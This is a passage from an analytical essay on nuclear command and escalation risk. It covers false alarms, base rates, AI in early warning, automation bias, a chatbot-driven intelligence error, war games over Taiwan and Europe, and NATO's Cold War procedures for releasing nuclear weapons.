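Petrov's duty was to judge whether the warning was sound and report to his superiors, who would inform the general staff and the country's leaders. He had no authority to launch anything. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats a common version of the story in which Petrov chose not to alert his superiors. Petrov later said he telephoned them and reported a false alarm.

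Petrov had several reasons for reporting a false alarm. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because the five that the system reported would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He was an engineer, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. Colleagues who watched the satellite images directly had not seen a missile. Ground radars could not detect a missile until it rose above their horizon, so he had to report before they could help. He said later that he had never been sure the alarm was false. The radars found nothing, and investigators concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

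Even if Petrov had reported an attack, the Soviet Union would have retaliated only if the general staff had believed him and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had ordered a strike. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have decided to use nuclear weapons based on data from a single system. But the analyst Bruce Blair thought that leaders would have retaliated if their own officers had told them an attack was under way and they had only minutes to decide. The mission had an interest in sounding reassuring, and Blair was guessing about people who never received the warning. If Andropov had been willing to wait for radar data, the lack of any missiles on radar would have given him a good reason to hold off.

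Petrov stopped a false warning before it reached people who knew less than he did about the satellites' weaknesses, though he probably did not save the world single-handedly. It mattered which human was in the loop. Petrov said that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to obey orders, and that they would have reported an attack.

### How often an alarm is real

Petrov's doubts were reasonable, even though the computer reported an attack with high confidence, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every five years, that the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and that the system never misses a real attack. Over 1,000 years, officers would see about 200 false alarms and one real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real would be 1 in 201, or about 0.5%.

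In general, the chance is *a* / (*a* + *f*), where *a* is the yearly chance of an attack and *f* is the number of false alarms a year. The table shows how this chance changes when the sensors improve tenfold, and when a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 10 a year.

| Assumed situation | False alarms a year | Chance of attack a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, original sensors | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.5% |
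| Peacetime, better sensors | 0.02 | 0.001 | 5% |
| Crisis, original sensors | 0.2 | 0.1 | 33% |
| Crisis, better sensors | 0.02 | 0.1 | 83% |

With the better sensors, about 95% of peacetime alarms would still be false. The system would raise a false alarm only once in fifty years, so engineers could truthfully call it excellent, but an officer who heard the siren would still be right to doubt it. He would probably doubt it less than Petrov did, because nobody on his shift would ever have seen the system fail.

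Better sensors are still worth having unless trust in them grows faster than their accuracy. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that a leader acts on one. If false alarms become ten times rarer, the risk rises only if leaders become more than ten times as likely to act on each one. For example, if leaders would have acted on 1% of alarms from a system they distrusted, they would have to act on more than 10% from the better system for the risk to rise.

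The same signal from the same satellites is almost certainly false outside a crisis but has a one-in-three chance of being real during one. Only the chance that the enemy would attack has changed, and leaders have to estimate that chance themselves. If they exaggerate the enemy's hostility, they will also trust every alarm too much. The problem may be worse than the table shows, because forces on alert move around more and give the sensors more to misread. Even with the better sensors, one crisis alarm in six would be false, and a leader who acted on it would start a nuclear war.

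Petrov also knew that the alarm showed only five missiles. Suppose that only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few, while nearly every false alarm would look that small. Seeing five missiles would then divide the odds of a real attack by about 50. Even in the crisis with the original sensors, the odds would drop from 1 to 2 to 1 to 100, or about 1%. This argument depends on the belief that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The Pentagon now plans to put more weight on limited nuclear use, so a Russian officer today would have less reason to dismiss an alarm showing a small attack.

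A second kind of sensor helps even more, provided that it fails for different reasons. If ground radars wrongly confirmed only one false satellite alarm in 100, a peacetime alarm from both would be real about a third of the time, up from 0.5%. But sensors that seem independent may share a weakness. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which then displayed a large Soviet attack. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the attack for real. A realistic training tape contains the data that every sensor would produce in an attack, so officers had to look outside that data to find the mistake. They checked directly with the warning stations, which had detected nothing.

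### The minutes available

Much of the time pressure on a president comes from the option of launch on warning, which means firing land-based missiles before the enemy's warheads can destroy them in their silos. A missile from Russia takes 30 minutes to arrive, and the radar check, the order and the launch itself take up about 13 of those. Officers also need part of the remaining 17 to assess the warning, reach the president and explain the options, so he may have under ten minutes to decide. A missile from a nearby submarine could leave him almost no time.

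A president has to decide quickly when he thinks he is responding to an attack, but Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some other scenarios. Truman and Eisenhower had that much time in Korea, and a president considering first use in a regional war would probably have it too.

This makes the choice of weapons as important as the quality of the warning. Lin points out that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would not need to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous. He takes no position on whether the United States should give them up. A president can also keep the missiles and choose to ride out the attack, relying on submarines to retaliate. The president would risk losing the missiles in their silos, but would find out whether anything explodes, which no software can establish in advance.

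### What the military wants from AI

American early-warning systems already rely partly on automation to detect and track possible launches. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) writes that AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". He added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

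Lin's other possible uses for AI include predicting when parts will fail, planning flight paths for cruise missiles, and suggesting courses of action to commanders before or during a war. The public does not know how any country uses AI for particular tasks in nuclear command. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal decision procedures, but he thought AI would almost certainly spread into neighbouring systems.

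Jon Wolfsthal, the director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, told Politico that the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on whether and how to integrate AI into NC3. Futurism, which quoted his remarks, also quoted a senior official as saying that the administration supported human control over nuclear weapons. That commitment doesn't settle most of the practical questions. Lin imagines a chain in which AI processes and combines the data from satellites and radars, then gives the leader a high-confidence recommendation, with no other person involved. The leader would technically be in the loop, but would know nothing about the attack except what the AI reported. In that chain, Petrov would have had no colleagues watching the raw images and no reason of his own to question the rating on the screen.

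Lin also proposes that a use of AI is less risky if mistakes do little harm, if people have time to review the output, if they can check it against known facts, and if the rest of the system works without it. Predicting when a part will fail does well by most of these standards, but recognising a nuclear attack does badly. A mistake could be catastrophic, and people have only minutes to review the output. Nobody has data from a real missile attack on a nuclear power, so engineers would have to train and test the system on simulations. Lin thinks AI is particularly unsuited to judging an enemy's intentions, because there is seldom a clear right answer to check against.

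### Automation bias

Keating and Lin both worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and to overlook problems it does not flag. Psychologists have measured it mostly in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task that required watching gauges and responding to events. Half of the students had a computer aid that was usually right but occasionally failed. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it missed the event about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, well over half of its users followed it, even though the gauges were correct and the students had been told to rely on the gauges.

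In a related study, Mosier and Skitka found that experienced airline pilots also made both kinds of error in a simulator. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Officers who handle nuclear warnings presumably feel very accountable, so their error rate may be lower than that of students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. But the officers also have less time to check, and a wrong answer in either direction could be catastrophic.

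Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. If the same is true of officers, a short training course might make some of them more credulous.

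Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify members of Hamas. The report said that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's choices, although as many as 10% of them were wrong. Soldiers who approve targets all day are most like the analysts and watch officers who handle machine output every day and decide what to pass up to a president. The comparison fits the president less well, because he may face only one nuclear warning in his life.

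### A report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen revealed the episode on CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), and Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) summarises what four unnamed sources told them. A special operations analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence from the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military.

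Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials discovered that the report was wrong and that a chatbot had helped to produce it. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and the account rests on those four people. The error came very close to causing a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states, with a human in charge at every step, although boarding the ship might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic protest. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts the small reaction to this episode with the public alarm over AI systems that might turn against people on their own.

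The analyst's second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. People are somewhat suspicious of a chatbot's answer on a screen, but the same answer in the usual format of an intelligence report looks like the work of trained people. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources. She said AI makes it much easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

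The year before, Shanahan had proposed that leaders require intelligence staff to disclose any use of generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images) in assessments that support nuclear options. If ordinary military intelligence had been subject to such a rule, officers might have questioned the report on the ship before any aircraft took off. Shanahan also judged language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the case for disclosure does not depend on how good they are, because people check a source less often when it is rarely wrong, as the base-rate example suggests.

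He also worried about deliberate deception. An enemy could fake a recording of a leader, or feed false indicators into systems that pass their output to other systems. The same error would then reach a president from several sources and look like independent confirmation, as the training tape did to the officers in 1979.

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay published by AI Frontiers, objects that the alarming scenarios require a leader either to ask an AI for advice on a nuclear strike or to have handed it the decision beforehand, both of which it considers politically very unlikely. That may well be true of presidents, who have little reason to share such a decision with a chatbot. But some commanders do seem to want this kind of help. Futurism quotes an account of combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run American forces in a region, asking for a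 way to draw on war-game results in a crisis. AI can also influence a military operation without any leader asking for its advice, as it did in the ship episode, where the analyst was far below the president.

### When the information is accurate

More accurate AI would have prevented the mistake about the ship, but Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that accuracy would not be enough. Their article, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk. He and Lin base part of their argument on the 2024 survey about a nuclear strike on Iran, in which explicit casualty figures did not prevent psychic numbing.

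Slovic and Lin add that a crisis narrows attention. Saving troops or stopping an attack is easy to picture and feels urgent. The later effects of a nuclear war, such as ruined harvests and the collapse of hospitals, are remote and hard to imagine, so they get less weight than they deserve. AI adds to this pressure by delivering warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. In one of their examples, AI detects that an enemy's mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes this as a possible sign of attack. But the enemy might equally be moving them because it fears being attacked. The detection is correct, but without it the official might never have had to interpret the movement.

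Slovic and Lin want institutions that protect leaders from their own worst impulses. Their argument applies to any source of information, and presidents misjudged enemies long before AI. AI changes how much information arrives and how fast. The size of that effect is hard to estimate because the survey tested how people respond to numbers and options, not to large volumes of machine-generated reports.

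### Whether AI would give leaders more time

The argument for using AI in early warning rests on the same shortage of time. Lin accepts that AI could resolve conflicting signals faster. If analysts needed six minutes to assess a warning and AI reduced that to two, the president would have four more minutes to think, which is a lot when he has fewer than ten. Shanahan is critical on balance but agrees that AI could make detection more consistent and give leaders a better view of events. Better information before an alarm also helps, because a government that can see the enemy's bombers on the ground and submarines in port has less reason to believe a sudden warning. In 1983, an AI that compared the satellite signal with the position of the sun might have identified the false alarm within seconds.

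These are real advantages, and opponents of AI in early warning need to explain why they would give them up. Human analysts are slow and tired, and people make mistakes too, as when someone loaded the training tape in 1979.

However, AI cannot bring the radar check forward by much, because radars cannot detect a missile before it rises above their horizon. Any minutes AI does save will help a president only if they go to him. Cotton's phrase was "accelerate decision-making", and a military that can assess a warning in two minutes may come to expect a faster decision too. Governments could prevent this by keeping the old deadline and using the extra time to look for reasons the alarm might be false.

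An enemy's AI may also take away the time that a country's own AI saves. Shanahan and Lin both describe AI that helps find mobile missile launchers and submarines, the forces hardest to destroy in a first strike. A president who trusts his submarines to survive can wait out a doubtful warning. If he thinks the enemy can find them, he has a reason to launch early, and assessing the warning faster doesn't remove that reason.

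## War games about what follows a first nuclear strike

After a first nuclear explosion, the pressure on leaders to fire early would grow, and they would face other pressures too. Chris McGuire predicts that under these pressures "all bets are off." Officers, officials and scholars have acted out nuclear wars in games since the 1950s, and the records of some games are now at least partly public.

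### How one strike could lead to others

Once one side crosses the firebreak between conventional and nuclear fighting, Schelling's limit of no nuclear weapons is gone, and each side has to guess what new limit the other will accept. If China fired three nuclear weapons at troops on Taiwan, it might hope to establish a rule of "only a few, and only at soldiers". American commanders might accept targeting only soldiers but decide they needed ten weapons to undo the damage. In *Confronting Armageddon*, Mark Cancian (2024) quotes the former Pentagon official Alain Enthoven, who argued in 1975 that a nuclear war has "no recognizable firebreaks or stopping points" and would become a general one.

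A limited strike can also look like the start of a large one. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, but they can't tell how powerful its warhead is. Some American submarine missiles carry a low-yield warhead, but others of the same type carry much more powerful ones. An enemy officer who saw one launched would not know which kind it carried, or whether many more would follow. A third country could misread the launch too. In the Taiwan games that Cancian describes, American players generally avoided land-based missiles because these would have to fly over Russia to reach China.

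Bunn lists "use them or lose them" among the pressures that might lead a leader to use nuclear weapons first. This pressure would be stronger once a war had gone nuclear, because the enemy's next targets might be airfields, missile silos and command posts. A commander who expects to lose his weapons in the next hour gives up little, in a narrow military sense, by firing them now. His enemy can reason the same way, and each knows that the other can. Submarines and mobile launchers that can survive an attack reduce this pressure.

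Leaders may also escalate because they expect the next step to be the last. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report* describes two Taiwan games in which the players representing China were willing to consider limited nuclear use because they did not expect a nuclear reply. Suppose leaders on both sides always believe their next strike has a 70% chance of making the enemy stop. They would then put the chance of five failures in a row at about 0.2% (0.3 to the fifth power). If the real chance of success is 30%, the chance of five failures is about 17%. Each failure should teach a leader that the enemy is stubborn, but by then more of his own people have died, which makes it harder to stop without having gained anything.

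### Kahn's ladder and escalating to end a war

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist formerly at the RAND Corporation, gave the best-known description of this process in *On Escalation* (1965). He imagined a ladder of 44 rungs, from a vague crisis at the bottom to "spasm" war at the top, in which both sides fire everything they have without thinking. Thresholds divide the rungs into groups. One separates conventional from nuclear fighting, and higher ones mark the start of attacks on each side's homeland and then on its cities. Deliberate nuclear use begins at rung 21, with a strike meant mainly as a demonstration, so more than half of the rungs are stages of nuclear war.

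Kahn argued that leaders could pause on a rung of the escalation ladder or climb back down. Strategists who built on this idea sought "escalation dominance", an advantage at the current level of fighting and at every higher one, so that the enemy would gain nothing by climbing. The metaphor works only if both sides see roughly the same ladder, and one government may regard a strike as a single rung while the other sees it as five.

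A side that is losing a war could also climb the ladder to end it, using a few nuclear weapons to shock the enemy into stopping, in the belief that the enemy would be too frightened to reply. Western analysts call this "escalate to de-escalate" and usually attribute it to Russia. On ChinaTalk, Pranay Vaddi paraphrased the Russian academic Sergey Karaganov's argument as a call to set off one nuclear weapon so that everyone would remember how terrible these weapons are and listen to Russia. NATO had a similar idea during the Cold War. Its doctrine had three stages: direct defence, deliberate escalation and, if those failed, a general nuclear response.

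W. Andrew Terrill, quoted in a study of nuclear strategy that The Republic of Agora (2024) reposted, identifies the basic difficulty with such plans. A government has to fight hard enough to get what it wants while persuading the enemy not to use its most powerful weapons, but in a war both sides usually want to use as much of their strength as they can.

### Carte Blanche

NATO held its Carte Blanche air exercise from 20 to 27 June 1955. According to official Canadian records reproduced in *1 Air Division*, about 3,000 aircraft took part. NATO's 4th Allied Tactical Air Force and the US Strategic Air Command played against NATO's 2nd Tactical Air Force. The purpose was to practise a nuclear air war, so nobody had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first.

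The two sides set off 335 imaginary nuclear weapons, 268 of them inside West Germany, according to Isegoria's *Tactical nuclear war, Wykeham-Barnes concluded, favored the aggressor* (2025). Officials put the German toll at 1.7 million dead and 3.5 million wounded (The National Interest's *A War Game Was NATO’s First Glimpse Into How a Nuclear War*). West Germany's own air force took no part because it would not officially exist for another six months (Bundeswehr's *History of defence planning*). After the details leaked to the magazine *Der Spiegel*, opposition to nuclear weapons rose in the polls.

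Peter Wykeham-Barnes, the British chief of staff of NATO's air forces in the region, told reporters that tactical nuclear war favoured the aggressor, but that nobody would win an all-out atomic war. Carte Blanche is poor evidence about escalation because the players had no chance to stop. It is more useful as evidence of what a "limited" war would mean to the people living where it was fought. Four-fifths of the bombs in the exercise fell on West Germany, which NATO was meant to defend, yet planners in Washington could call such a war limited if no bombs fell on America or Russia.

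### Proud Prophet

In 1983 the Pentagon ran Proud Prophet, a secret game that left the main choices to the players. Several hundred people from the armed services, the CIA and the State Department played around the clock for 12 days, spread over seven weeks. Schelling proposed the game and led the umpires. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the final American decisions through stand-ins, because Weinberger feared that players would behave differently if they knew he was involved. The official report is heavily redacted. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* reconstructs the game mainly from the recollections of two participants, Phillip Karber and Paul Bracken.

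The Soviet team began by releasing a biological agent in Bonn, the West German capital. Soviet and allied forces then invaded West Germany and attacked NATO air bases with chemical weapons. When they started to break through in the north, Weinberger ordered the limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded with similar weapons, and the front stabilised. Both sides then escalated to longer-range nuclear weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges across Europe. Next they used strategic weapons against military targets, which also damaged nearby cities. Western Europe and Poland were now in ruins, though neither team had attacked the continental United States, or the European part of the Soviet Union except for bases around Kaliningrad. Weinberger then ordered the general nuclear response, and the game ended with half a billion dead.

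Both sides kept fighting after the front had stabilised, when the original military reason for using nuclear weapons had largely gone. They used a hotline to explain their actions, but neither believed the other. The official report concluded that signals which seem simple and clear to one side "are hard for the other side to understand, even in a game". Bracken says that Weinberger and Vessey afterwards discarded both early nuclear use and launch on warning. They had assumed that a limited strike would lead the Soviet Union to accept a ceasefire.

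Proud Prophet supports the more alarming meaning of "all bets are off", that escalation is almost certain. But the game was run only once, and Americans played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as US experts understood them. The Western side followed a doctrine whose last stage was all-out nuclear war. Players who work through such a plan are likely to reach its last stage, so the result may reflect NATO's doctrine more than nuclear war in general. Real governments do have doctrines, though, and their officers train to follow them.

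### Fifteen wars over Taiwan

The best evidence comes from a game that researchers ran fifteen times in 2024. Mark Cancian, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, designed it with Matthew Cancian of the Naval War College and Eric Heginbotham of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The 85 players were specialists in military operations, Asia or nuclear weapons, and about a third had held senior posts. They acted as military commanders, in American, Chinese and Japanese teams, during a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. Each turn covered three and a half days, after which a team could offer the enemy a ceasefire. Players could only recommend nuclear strikes to their national leaders, who were played by the umpires. The umpires approved every request, but the players did not know in advance that they would.

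Fear of losing led to nearly all the nuclear strikes. The invasion usually began well, but between the third and fifth weeks China ran short of ships to supply its troops on the island. Some China teams feared that defeat would bring down the Communist Party, so they "gambled for resurrection", taking a huge risk because the alternative looked just as bad. Seven China teams used nuclear weapons first. One American team also did, because it wrongly believed it was losing after heavy early losses.

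Five of the fifteen runs involved no nuclear use. In two more, China only carried out a test or set off a weapon high in the atmosphere, where its electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. The table shows the other eight, as Cancian's game-by-game appendix describes them.

| Run | First strike on a target, and day of the war | What followed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | China: three warheads on Taiwanese troops, day 31 | The US hit China's troops on Taiwan with about ten tactical weapons | Return to the pre-war position |
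| 9 | China: five warheads on Taiwanese troops, day 36 | No American nuclear reply; Japan urged a settlement | China kept part of Taiwan |
| 13 | China: 19 low-yield weapons on Taiwanese troops, day 15 | No American nuclear reply | China kept part of Taiwan |
| 11 | China: air bases in Japan and military targets on Taiwan, day 15 | The US hit China's nuclear forces; China hit Alaska and Hawaii | China kept part of Taiwan |
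| 6 | US: more than 1,000 warheads on China's nuclear forces, day 8 | China hit US nuclear forces, Taiwanese troops and Honolulu | China kept part of Taiwan |
| 2 | China: one weapon on a leadership bunker in Taipei, day 12 | China threatened Japan on day 21, and the US hit the city of Ningbo | General exchange |
| 4 | China: Taiwanese troops, day 14 | Each side hit the other's nuclear forces, then the US attacked cities | General exchange |
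| 10 | China: about 50 weapons on US warships, day 21 | The US hit warning systems with conventional weapons; China issued an ultimatum | General exchange |

Three of the eight nuclear wars ended in a general exchange that would have killed hundreds of millions of people. The other five stopped short of a general exchange, but only runs 5, 9 and 13 were limited in any ordinary sense. In run 6, the American attack would have killed at least 10 million people in China almost at once, and the exchange caused several million American casualties. In runs 9 and 13, the United States never fired a nuclear weapon. Run 5 was therefore the only war in which both sides used nuclear weapons and confined them to the battlefield.

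In run 5, the American reply destroyed almost all of China's fighting strength on Taiwan. Matthew Cancian (2025), in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, writes that eight weapons were needed to neutralise the Chinese force. The China team nearly responded with more nuclear strikes, but held back when the United States promised not to recognise an independent Taiwan.

The general exchanges did not all follow immediately after the first strike. In run 2, nine days passed between the bomb on Taipei and the American attack on Ningbo, while the United States tried to keep fighting conventionally. *Confronting Armageddon* attributes the disaster in all three runs to American attacks on Chinese cities in its main text, but according to its appendix, the United States had replied only with conventional weapons in run 10, and China attacked cities first after its 24-hour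 ultimatum expired. Avoiding nuclear retaliation therefore does not guarantee safety, especially if the conventional reply damages the enemy's early-warning systems.

A similar reply had the opposite result in run 12. China set off a single nuclear weapon high above the Pacific, the United States struck Chinese command posts with conventional hypersonic missiles, and China agreed to withdraw from Taiwan. This China team was much less committed to nuclear war, which may explain the difference, but the American players could not have known that. The outcomes surprised both the players who had struck first and the designers.

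Most of the nuclear wars in these runs stopped before a general exchange, which is evidence against the idea that escalation is almost certain after first use. The runs fit very well with the weaker meaning of "all bets are off", which is that nobody can predict the outcome.

In these games, the fear of losing nuclear weapons seemed to put less pressure on teams to use them than many analysts expected. American players sank Chinese missile submarines with conventional weapons in two runs, and in one they deliberately hunted China's nuclear forces and struck at its leaders. No China team answered these attacks with nuclear weapons, because each believed that enough of its missiles would survive. Even after the huge American nuclear strikes in runs 6 and 11, the China teams kept some mobile missiles in reserve and bargained by threatening to fire them. The losses from the conventional attacks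 were modest, though, and a country with fewer or more vulnerable missiles might react differently.

### The case that a nuclear war can be contained

Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, pointed out that governments in the Second World War could tell tactical from strategic bombing and avoid the latter when they had political reasons to. He saw no obvious reason why nuclear weapons would make the distinction harder. James Schlesinger turned similar thinking into policy as defence secretary in the 1970s, when he had planners prepare limited nuclear options so that a president would have intermediate choices between "surrender and suicide". The underlying argument is that both sides would still have their cities to lose after a first strike, so each would have a very strong reason to stop if it believed the other would too.

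The Taiwan games support part of this. Nobody gave the players a list of permitted targets, yet no China team began by attacking cities, and only one attacked Japan. The teams assumed that either kind of attack would bring American nuclear retaliation. A new limit therefore did emerge after nuclear weapons had been used, which counts against Enthoven's claim that a nuclear war has no stopping points. This limit was roughly where Kahn had put one of his higher thresholds. None of the wars that passed it, with the two sides attacking each other's cities, stopped before a general exchange.

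The new limit was harder to recognize than a limit of no nuclear use. Two American teams aimed at military sites inside Chinese cities and considered these military strikes, but the China teams counted the civilian deaths and treated the strikes as attacks on cities. Even the strikes that stayed within the limit would have killed between 80,000 and 350,000 civilians on Taiwan, although nearly all the weapons were aimed at soldiers in less populated areas.

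Supporters of limited war disagree about what would keep it limited. The games gave little support to those who rely on escalation dominance. The United States had about 1,550 warheads to China's 840, but its lead neither deterred the China teams nor won better terms from them. The games gave more support to Kahn's advice on how to stop a war. He wrote that neither side should demand unconditional surrender, and that negotiations should begin when the war does. In the games, teams found it easier to accept a demand to stop fighting in place than a demand to give up ground. People generally take bigger risks to keep what they have than to gain something new, which would explain the difference.

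In runs 9 and 13, the war stayed limited because the United States accepted a settlement that rewarded China for using nuclear weapons. Accepting it may well have been the right choice in those wars, but other governments would have learned that escalating to end a war can work.

In *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, Leo Keay and Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, make a more recent case that escalation can be controlled. They report on Azure Dragon, a game they ran once, in October 2025, with 15 players. The game began three weeks into a war set in 2030. By the fourth and last turn, China was winning on Taiwan, and the Americans were almost out of precision weapons and jet fuel. The American team then ordered its bombers to attack Chinese air bases, including some on the mainland, with both nuclear and conventional weapons. No team in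 the CSIS and MIT games had used nuclear weapons to make up for a shortage of conventional ones.

Keay and Peters conclude that nuclear escalation "could be contained below the level of a large-scale strategic exchange", but their game stopped at the first nuclear strike and did not test what would happen next. Both teams preferred military targets, and three-quarters of the players' survey answers agreed that careful targeting could keep nuclear use within the region. However, the China team said that it had agreed at every stage to retaliate and would have considered nuclear bursts over air bases in the continental United States. Keay and Peters also write that a large-scale nuclear exchange would have followed if the game had continued. Their later work, based on simulations with AI models, suggests that a limited nuclear war could settle into what the Heritage Foundation calls a fragile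 "optimal instability", in which both sides are tempted to escalate but want to avoid an unlimited war.

### What games leave out

Even fifteen runs are too few to estimate how often limited use would stay limited. The eight nuclear wars all shared one scenario and one set of rules, so they are not a random sample of possible wars. If they were, three general exchanges in eight would still be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 9% to 76%, at 95% confidence. Most other games have had fewer runs. *Avoiding the Brink* (2023), by the Washington think tank CNAS, drew on two exploratory exercises about Taiwan. The China team used a nuclear weapon in the exercise set in 2030 but not in the one set in 2027, which might be due to China's larger arsenal in 2030 or to different players.

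The rules of a game affect how its wars end. The CSIS and MIT teams had ready-made ceasefire terms and a reliable way to send them, while in a real nuclear war the leaders might be dead or out of touch with their forces. Play normally continued until the teams settled or fought a general exchange, so a long, low-level nuclear war was hardly possible. The umpires also approved every strike, whereas real political leaders might have refused. For this reason, the designers warn against treating the frequency of nuclear use in their games as its likelihood in a real war.

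In many other games, the organisers decide in advance that someone will use nuclear weapons. The scenario in the Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) included limited Russian nuclear strikes and a North Korean demonstration explosion. The Atlantic Council's *A rising nuclear double-threat in East Asia* describes its two exercises as "not truly 'free play'".

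Before NATO's Able Archer exercise began in November 1983, NATO's commander had already decided how large its nuclear exchange would be, according to after-action reports published by the National Security Archive. In the exercise, the Archive says, a limited strike by the NATO side failed to stop the invaders, and commanders then asked for and carried out a much larger one. Because the exchange was scripted, this sequence is not evidence that escalation is uncontrollable, or of what players would have chosen. Scripts are still useful for practising procedures or studying how people respond to a nuclear attack.

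Players also know that nobody will die, which could bias the results in either direction. The designers of the Taiwan games suggest that a real leader who saw a destroyed city might try to end the war when a player would keep fighting. But players in Proud Prophet grew genuinely angry, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money, and leaders whose own people were dying would probably be far angrier.

Running more games would show how different players behave under a given set of rules, but not whether leaders in a real war would behave like those players. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) identifies the same problem for people who estimate the probability of nuclear use. To test their estimates, they would need to compare them with many real nuclear strikes and near misses.

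## NATO's battlefield release plans and decisions delegated after first use

In the Taiwan games, players asked for nuclear strikes and the umpires always agreed. During the Cold War, NATO's armies had real procedures for such requests. They feared that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would use its larger conventional forces to break through in West Germany, and they planned to stop it with short-range nuclear weapons if necessary. Their manuals set out which decisions political leaders would keep after agreeing to first use and which would pass to commanders.

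### From the corps to the president and back

A request to use nuclear weapons normally started with a corps commander, a general in charge of several divisions. Before a war, his staff worked out where the enemy was most likely to break through and prepared a "package" of weapons for each place. The US Army's *FM 100-5*, its main operations manual in 1976, defined a package as a group of nuclear weapons of specific yields, for use in a specified area within a limited time. Divisions proposed targets, and the corps combined them.

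If an attack began to succeed, the commander would ask for one of these packages. He had to ask early because the Army wanted him to have enough troops left to keep fighting after the strike. He also had to report what had happened and what he had already done to strengthen the defence.

The corps commander's request went first to an army group and then to NATO's command for Central Europe. From there it went to the headquarters of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, to NATO's Military Committee, and finally to the US president and defence secretary. Their approval, which the Army called "release", came back down the chain with whatever limits they had set. Higher commanders could also order a strike that no corps had requested.

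Jerry Sollinger (1983), an American artillery officer, wrote in *Improving US Theater Nuclear Doctrine* that the Army allowed 24 hours for a request to use nuclear weapons and the answer, and another six hours for moving weapons, warning friendly troops and calculating how to fire. The request passed through ten levels of command, four of which made major decisions. The plan gave the Military Committee two hours for consultation, and the president and defence secretary three.

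The crews would then fire the whole package as a "pulse" lasting minutes, within a window usually measured in hours. The US Army hoped that a short burst would show the enemy that NATO was limiting its use of nuclear weapons. Sollinger expected a nuclear reply and thought it "risky if not stupid" to assume that the enemy would see a nuclear barrage as restraint.

### A political decision in the form of an artillery request

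The timetable assumed that political leaders would decide within hours, but NATO never settled how they would decide. Most of the weapons were American, and the governments of the countries where they might explode wanted a say in their use. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history by Jeffrey Michaels that uses declassified NATO papers, traces the argument. The Americans refused to give any ally a veto. In 1962 they agreed to consult NATO's council before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, but only "if time permitted".

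In 1963, the nuclear strategist Klaus Knorr suggested that five governments could decide by majority vote in wartime whether to use a proposed NATO missile force. Three governments without nuclear weapons could then have outvoted the United States and Britain and ordered a nuclear strike. Officials instead kept the process vague to avoid exposing their divisions. Majnemer (2025) concludes in *A Nuclear Veto?* that the conflict between quick release and consultation was "obfuscated rather than resolved". Kamp (2025), in a policy brief for the German Council on Foreign Relations, noted that there had been little discussion of how NATO would approve nuclear use today.

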